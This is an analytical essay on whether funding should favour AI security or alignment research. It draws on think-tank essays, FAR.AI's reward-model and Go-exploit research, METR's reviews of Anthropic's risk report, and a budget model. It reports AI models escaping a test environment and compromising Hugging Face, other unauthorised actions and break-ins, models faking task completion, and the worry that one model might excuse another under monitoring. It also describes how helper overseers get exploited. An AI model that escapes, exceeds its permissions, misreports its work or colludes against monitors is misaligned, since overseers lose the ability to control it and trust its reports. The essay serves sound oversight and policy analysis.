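Criminals and researchers are already getting past the defences of AI agents, and most of the fixes are available. Catastrophic misalignment has not happened. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that misalignment deserves more attention from policymakers, but acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour appears only in stress tests that researchers built to provoke it.

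Security work is also easier to check than alignment work. The electricity company can send its agent 500 forged emails, count how many succeed, change something and repeat the test. The results go out of date as attackers improve, but they measure what the company is worried about. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to test whether AI systems might try to escape human control as they become more powerful. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

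Narayanan and Kapoor offer a third reason in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main defences against misalignment, like those against misuse, belong downstream of the model. Better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure would protect the public from a misaligned AI as well as from a criminal. If they are right, money spent on security helps with both problems, and a funder doesn't have to know which is worse.

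Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee.

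This is a strange reason to put alignment research second. Astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid. Further research that could show the risk of misalignment is zero would be very valuable, and much of it would be alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor do support some alignment research. They regard deception by AI models as an important engineering problem, and they point out that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals.

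The claim about downstream defences is sound for harm that has to pass through a check outside the model. A payment system that rejects unknown accounts will do so whatever the agent's reason for trying to pay one. The claim is weaker when the agent has detailed information about the checks from working with them every day, or when the company has asked it to help maintain them.

### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan develop the policy side of this argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain models.

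Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare restrictions on AI models with nuclear weapons control, which was enormously costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of capabilities by a few months and governments would have to keep tightening them.

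They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For cybersecurity, this means using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and paying researchers to report flaws in other products as well as those of technology companies. They cite the precedent of software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

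Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that organisations take years to trust AI with important work. They point out in the essay, however, that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. That is true of someone who attacks with his own AI, but anyone who wants to hijack an electricity company's agent has to wait until the company has one. Slow adoption therefore still gives some protection against the hijacking of AI systems built into infrastructure.

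Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a period when attackers had the advantage and teenagers could bring down major websites. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. They say governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

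All this makes a good case for resilience over restrictions on models. It makes a weaker case for prioritizing security over alignment research, because funding research on a model's goals restricts nobody. A government could fund both security and alignment research without adopting any measure that Kapoor and Narayanan object to.

### The case for alignment first

Cybersecurity already has far more money and people than AI safety research. In July 2025, the market research firm Gartner forecast that organisations would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety research and about 500 in related work such as policy. On those figures, cybersecurity has more than 9,000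 workers for each technical AI safety researcher.

No one publishes a reliable total for spending on alignment, because most of it probably happens inside AI companies. Two outside funds give an idea of the scale. In February 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. Together these come to about $60 million, or one four-thousandth of Gartner's forecast.

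The comparison is uneven because the security figures include everyone who runs a firewall or resets a password, while the AI safety figures mostly count researchers. Only a small share of security staff work on AI agents, and some AI safety researchers work on security. The numbers are also more than a year old, in a field that grows quickly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. That number is a quarter of McAleese's estimate for the whole technical AI safety field.

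The more important question is who will pay for the next piece of work. An AI developer loses customers if criminals hijack its agents, so it has a reason to pay for security whatever governments do. It also has a reason to fix everyday misalignment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written in April 2026, describes models that try to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of doing it, which annoys paying customers. Work on rare and disastrous failures has no paying customer. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

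However, some parts of security also lack a paying customer. Very little of Gartner's $240 billion goes to protecting the schools and small utilities that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. A water company with two IT staff may be as neglected as any branch of alignment research.

The other argument for putting alignment first is that a highly capable misaligned AI might defeat defences built for human attackers. It could run many copies of itself and look for flaws around the clock. If it worked inside the company, it would already have valid keys and know the monitoring well. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No outsider had hijacked the models, and Benton says hundreds of agents were involved.

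The Hugging Face incident is fairly strong evidence that today's models can get through real defences when nobody intends it. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because OpenAI was testing the models, people found out, and the damage was limited. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that defenders will have AI of their own. That is probably true, and it is the best hope for keeping up with a fast attacker. But their downstream defences would then depend on alignment, because a company has to be able to trust the AI it uses to guard against another.

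### AIs that check other AIs

FAR.AI raised this problem in March 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The paper focused mainly on weaknesses in "helper" systems, the AIs that developers use to train or check a "main" system that acts in the world.

A reward model is a common type of helper. People rate a sample of the main system's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read, and training adjusts the main system to get higher scores. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some kinds of bad answer, training will tend to make the main system produce them. Training can therefore exploit the reward model's errors without anyone intending an attack.

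FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation high for reward models and for methods in which AIs help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. It rated the risk lower for tools that only inspect the finished system, because training does not reward the main system for fooling them. FAR.AI was less worried about outsiders exploiting an aligned main system. Its researchers did not expect this to cause catastrophe directly, but they feared that an exploited system might fail to hold other, misaligned AIs in check.

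Their best evidence came from the board game Go, where the program KataGo was not hard to exploit despite playing better than any human. They trained a program to attack it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games, and a later version won 76% even when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move.

FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant" alignment, which assumes that helper systems have weaknesses and limits the consequences. Developers could deny the main system access to the tools that inspect it, use several unrelated tools so that one trick does not work on all of them, and return the main system to an earlier version whenever they improve its overseer. This approach applies security engineering to the training process and treats the AI as the intruder, and FAR.AI compared it to least privilege.

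Critics objected that a reward model only has to score the kinds of answer that the main system is currently giving, not withstand every possible input. If people keep rating fresh answers, they will notice and correct any loophole that the main system learns to exploit. On this view, a weak helper model makes training more expensive but not much more dangerous, and helper models should need fewer corrections as models improve.

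A defender of FAR.AI's position can reply that the number of corrections needed might grow faster than people can supply them, especially once the main system does work that people struggle to judge. Rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might also produce a system that is better at hiding it. The critics' argument is strongest where people can recognise a bad answer, and it weakens as the work gets harder.

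Later research partly supports each side. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original team, tested three defences for Go programs. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers trained them against attacks. With such training, larger models learned from fewer examples, as the critics had predicted. In every model tested, additional computing power still helped attackers more than defenders, although the trend suggested that very large models might eventually favour the defence.

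Developers still depend heavily on AI to review their models' work. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like the four known break-ins, software scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. No human team could have read that much, and finding the known cases is a good sign. But the first search, which also relied on AI agents, had not covered the records containing the fourth incident, and a Claude model might overlook or excuse this kind of behaviour in another Claude model.

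Anthropic also says that as models advance, it becomes harder to monitor them and to stop them from exploiting flaws in how training scores them. FAR.AI predicted this problem. The electricity company would face it on a small scale if it relied on one AI agent to approve another's switching plans.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government estimates that, over the next ten years, there is a 10% chance that attackers will hijack AI systems in its infrastructure and cause $1 billion of damage, and a 2% chance that misaligned AI systems there will cause damage without an attacker. The government can afford to halve one of these risks.

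Halving the risk of a hijacking lowers it by 5 percentage points, while halving the risk of a misalignment failure lowers it by only 1 point. If both failures would do equal harm, the security work prevents five times as much expected harm.

If a misalignment failure would cost 100 times as much as a hijacking, or $100 billion, the expected loss (probability multiplied by cost) is $100 million for hijacking and $2 billion for misalignment. Halving the hijacking risk saves $50 million on average, and halving the misalignment risk saves $1 billion, twenty times as much. The two options save the same amount when misalignment costs five times as much as hijacking.

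But this assumes that the government can halve either risk for the same price. Security engineers know many ways to make hijacking less likely, while nobody knows how to halve the risk of misalignment. The table shows how the comparison depends on what $10 million could do for alignment, if the same amount is enough to halve the risk of hijacking.

| What $10 million achieves | Expected loss prevented |
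|---|---|
| Halves the risk of hijacking | $50 million |
| Halves the risk of misalignment | $1 billion |
| Cuts the risk of misalignment by a tenth | $200 million |
| Cuts it by 2.5% | $50 million |
| Cuts it by 1% | $20 million |

So alignment is the better purchase if $10 million spent on it can cut the risk from 2% to below 1.95%. No existing test could detect such a small change, so a government that insists on measurable results will always choose security, even when alignment is the better purchase.

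The answer also changes as the money is spent. If the first $10 million cuts the risk of hijacking from 10% to 5%, and another $10 million halves it again, the second payment saves only $25 million and a third would save $12.5 million. If $10 million spent on alignment cuts that risk by 1% and saves about $20 million, a government with $30 million should spend the first $20 million on security and the rest on alignment.

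This comparison depends heavily on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about downstream defences. If the security work also prevents a tenth of the expected loss from misalignment, it saves another $200 million, for a total of $250 million. To match the $1 billion saved by halving the risk of misalignment, it would have to prevent 47.5% of the expected loss from misalignment. Defences that stop a clumsy misaligned agent might prevent that much, but this would be much less likely if most of the expected loss came from AIs capable enough to get around them.

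If alignment researchers learned to make models reliably recognise whose instructions count, they would also reduce hijacking. In this example, however, the hijacking loss is so small compared with the misalignment loss that even eliminating it would add only $100 million.

The 2% is invented, and real estimates vary enormously. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one from the high end. At 10%, cutting the risk of misalignment by just a hundredth would reduce the expected loss by $100 million, twice as much as halving the risk of hijacking. That understates the benefit, since the death of everyone would cost far more than the $100 billion assumed here. Someone who put the risk at 0.01% would expect a loss of only $10 million and would spend the money on security. Most of the disagreement about priorities probably comes from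 such differences in estimated risk.

AI may also change how tractable each problem is. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can develop methods for reducing alignment failures, and found the results encouraging. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, the tests only approximated real behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training. If AI does make alignment research much cheaper, the same $10 million will reduce the risk more. AI also makes security research cheaper for both attackers and defenders.

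The electricity company has an easier decision than the government because it cannot do alignment research on a model it rents. Nearly all of its budget should therefore go to limits on the agent, monitoring, and staff who can work without it. The company can also ask vendors for evidence about how their models behave and refuse to buy if they don't provide it. An AI developer has to pay for both security engineering and alignment research, and a government can fund work that neither the company nor the developer has a reason to pay for.

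### Where institutions draw the line

Two governments shifted their AI safety institutes towards security in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

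The word "demonstrable" favours security for the same reason a demand for measurable results does. But an institute's name is a poor guide to its work, at least in Britain. The renamed institute launched the Alignment Project five months after the change, and in August 2026 it published the report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions.

AI companies treat the two fields as closely connected when they assess their own models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, part of the long section on misalignment concerns the models' goals and capabilities. Another part concerns barriers that would limit the harm if the company were wrong about both, such as protection of the model weights, isolated test environments, code review, and monitoring of the company's own agents. A security engineer would recognise nearly all of these measures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026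 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

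The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that the company has since offered to evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The criticisms are more credible because Anthropic let them appear when it could have blocked the review.

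If METR is right, neither field can take much credit for the low risk so far. Public safety depends on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, and every AI company is working to make its models more capable. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that this margin of safety is shrinking. With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

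Companies have at times responded by slowing down. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*). At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Six weeks is long enough for security engineers to fix a badly configured test environment, a kind of problem they know how to solve, but nobody can say how long it will take to solve alignment, which Anthropic itself calls "unsettled science".
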